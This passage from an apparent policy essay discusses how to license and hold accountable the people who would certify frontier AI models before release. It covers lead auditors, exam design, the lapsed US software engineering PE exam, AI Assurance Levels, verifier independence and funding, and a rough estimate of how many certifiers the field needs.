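Brundage and colleagues warn that accountability can become diluted when several organisations share an audit. They propose a lead auditor who coordinates the specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit. They cite research finding that requiring the lead auditor's signature improved results in financial auditing, but acknowledge that the lead could be one in name only, with a subcontractor doing all the real work. A panel with a lead signer therefore makes one person answerable for the gaps between specialists' fields, while each specialist answers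 for their own. A single competent certifier would be better than a panel that signs only as a group.

### What a licence would test

A licence is useful only if it distinguishes people who can do the job from people who cannot. Established professions do this with an agreed body of knowledge, an examination, experience requirements, and an organisation that can strike off members who fall short. Frontier AI evaluation has very little of this.

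The body of knowledge is incomplete. Researchers have published many test methods, and the AI Evaluator Forum has issued a standard, AEF-1, that covers matters such as evaluators' independence and access. But Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves. The federal government had a voluntary framework for reviewing such models by then but had not published it, so nobody could set an examination on it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework.

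There is not yet a licensing exam for individuals who assess frontier models, and no rule sets how much experience they need. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, followed by specialist endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. They suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income.

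The accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation for a related job, auditing AI agents against AIUC-1, the standard that the insurer AIUC uses. It can get full accreditation only after a "witness audit", in which it has to complete a real audit to the required standard. This accreditation belongs to the firm and concerns agents that businesses use, so it is little evidence of whether a particular person could judge a new frontier model. The witness audit is still worth copying for people who would certify frontier models.

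A sensible test for certifiers would give candidates the complete file on a released model, with some flaws added. One flaw might be a biology evaluation that the model could recognise as an evaluation, and another might be a claim about rare failures based on only 500 attempts. Candidates would find the flaws, decide what further evidence they needed, and say whether they would sign. A written exam on current methods would be easier to mark, but it would soon be out of date because the methods change quickly. For the same reason, the licence should expire after perhaps two years.

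No professional body can strike off an AI certifier either. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains that registering the members of a profession lets the state both control who enters it and penalise bad practice by withdrawing the right to work. Doctors, lawyers and securities brokers face this threat. The United States has no registration system for AI in particular. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke an IVO's licence, but a careless partner could presumably move to another IVO unless the Act's regulations prevented this.

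### The software examination that almost nobody took

The United States has already tried to license people who build software. A professional engineer (PE) holds a state licence to approve certain engineering work, such as bridge plans. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. Until 2006 it accepted experience alone, and for several years after that applicants had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering.

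Professional societies and the Texas licensing board began promoting a dedicated software engineering examination in 2007. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten state boards wrote letters in support. The next step was a study of what software engineers do and need to know, and the organisers expected to offer the examination within two and a half to three years. An AI examination that took as long to prepare would test methods that were several model generations old.

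The software examination opened in 2013. According to NCEES, the national council that runs engineering licensing examinations, 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that 15 people took it for the first time in April 2017, compared with 55 for naval architecture and 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES reviews any examination with fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. Its board voted in February 2018 to end the software examination, and the last sitting was in April 2019.

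The difficulty of the software engineering exam was probably not why so few people took it. In one year's NCEES results, 63% of its 16 first-time candidates passed, compared with 62% of the 1,608 in electrical power engineering. IEEE-USA InSight attributed the low numbers to a preliminary exam in general engineering, for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background. Tim Miller, who ran examinations at NCEES, gave NSPE a more basic reason, that it is hard to attract candidates if the state boards do not regulate the profession. Most software engineers could do the same work for the same employers without a licence.

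A release law would solve Miller's problem, because a developer could not launch a model without a licensed person's signature. But it could easily repeat the mistake IEEE-USA described. If the law required candidates to qualify first as engineers or accountants, it would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best.

### The auditors available now

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves. Auditors at the lowest level rely mostly on what the company tells them, while those at the highest could detect a determined attempt to deceive them.

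| Level | Typical length | Who would audit | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Accredited auditors, with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several accredited auditors, whom the developer does not pay | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
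| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates are the January estimates, and all the later ones depended on heavy investment. Many of the proposal's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they could benefit from more auditing, but they are also best placed to know what it requires. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

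An AAL-1 audit would be a weak basis for a personal certificate, because it would miss gaps between what a company's documents describe and what its staff do. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the company's tests and check that staff had followed the release procedure, which is roughly what a framework certificate needs. But an AAL-2 audit takes months, and developers release models every few months. An outside certifier would therefore have to follow the company's work all year rather than start once a model was finished, which would bring the risk of capture that Edwards described.

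The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act leaves most questions about competence to the government. An organisation applying to become an IVO must describe the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors, but the bill sets no minimum degree, examination or years of experience. Officials may appoint expert panels on particular risks to advise them on who should get a licence. An IVO may subcontract work it cannot do itself if it remains responsible for the result.

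The bill also allows for the possibility that nobody suitable applies. The largest developers need not hire an IVO until a year after the government first licenses one that can take on a client. This is prudent, but a shortage of qualified assessors could postpone the requirement indefinitely. Congress's audit office would report annually on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, and how independent of the industry they were.

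### Who chooses the verifier

An IVO could get a license under the bill only if it had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. But Weil objects that developers would typically select and pay their own IVOs, giving them a financial reason to be lenient. Current practice has the same weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims still rest on tests by the developers themselves or by vendors they have selected.

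A voluntary White House accord has made the problem more urgent. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, though no date has been set for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may conduct these assessments or what counts as a conflict of interest. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. She is still right that one developer could hire a demanding auditor and another the firm that designed its safeguards, and both would have kept their promise.

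Financial auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. An AI auditor that worked only for the six signatories, and equally for each, would get almost 17% of its income from each one. It could meet the usual limit only by finding other kinds of client. A higher limit may therefore be necessary, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, but the auditor could then lose a larger share of its income if a dissatisfied client left.

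ARI proposes instead that developers pay into a fund controlled by the regulator and that verifiers rotate between companies. At first, the government would do all the examining, because ARI thinks no healthy market in IVOs exists and is not sure one will develop. Later, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another, so a lenient report would stand out beside a strict one. Weil reports that Connecticut has created a pilot that allows it to approve up to five IVOs, and that Virginia has asked a commission to study the idea.

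Government examiners are in short supply as well. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a budget of $15 million. Sexton considers that too little to assess models systematically and wants at least $100 million a year. ARI expects the government to struggle eventually with the volume of work rather than with a lack of competence, but that assumes Congress provides the money and hiring powers ARI asks for. Brundage and colleagues are more doubtful, because most governments find it hard to recruit and keep enough specialists. Their doubt seems justified on present evidence, although a body with its own pay scales could compete for specialists better than an ordinary agency.

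### How many certifiers?

The number of certifiers can be estimated as

N = D × R × W × S ÷ 40

where D is the number of developers, R the certificates each needs in a year, W the weeks a signer spends on each certificate, and S the number of signers per certificate. Each certifier is assumed to have 40 working weeks a year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | 6 | 15 |
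| Certificates per developer each year | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Weeks of a signer's time per certificate | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Signers per certificate | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Certifiers needed** | **3** | **15** | **180** |
| Supporting specialists per certificate | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| **Specialists needed** | **12** | **72** | **720** |

The six developers signed the White House accord, and the high case adds foreign and smaller companies. The middle case assumes that each developer releases four new models a year and makes four changes large enough to need a new certificate. The high case assumes a separate signer for each of the five types of risk in ARI's proposal. All the figures except the number of signatories are assumptions, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If every developer had to employ its own certifier and a deputy, the six developers would need 12 people even in the low case.

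It should be possible to find 15 people to sign, but finding 72 specialists to support them would be harder because developers are hiring for the same skills. At the AAL-1 prices, the 48 certificates in the middle case would cost between $14 million and $29 million a year. The industry could afford that, but CAISI could not on its current total budget of $15 million.

The profession would be too small for a conventional examination. If 15 certifiers each served for five years, only three people would qualify each year, or six over two annual sittings. NCEES would review an examination with fewer than 50 candidates over two sittings. It would make more sense for a regulator to interview each candidate, watch them work through a real release, and then approve them individually, as British regulators do with senior managers in finance.

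A small profession is also difficult to discipline. Striking off one of 15 certifiers would remove almost 7% of the country's capacity and might delay several launches, so a regulator would be tempted to give a careless certifier another chance. The regulator should therefore approve more certifiers than the work requires, starting with a deputy for each.
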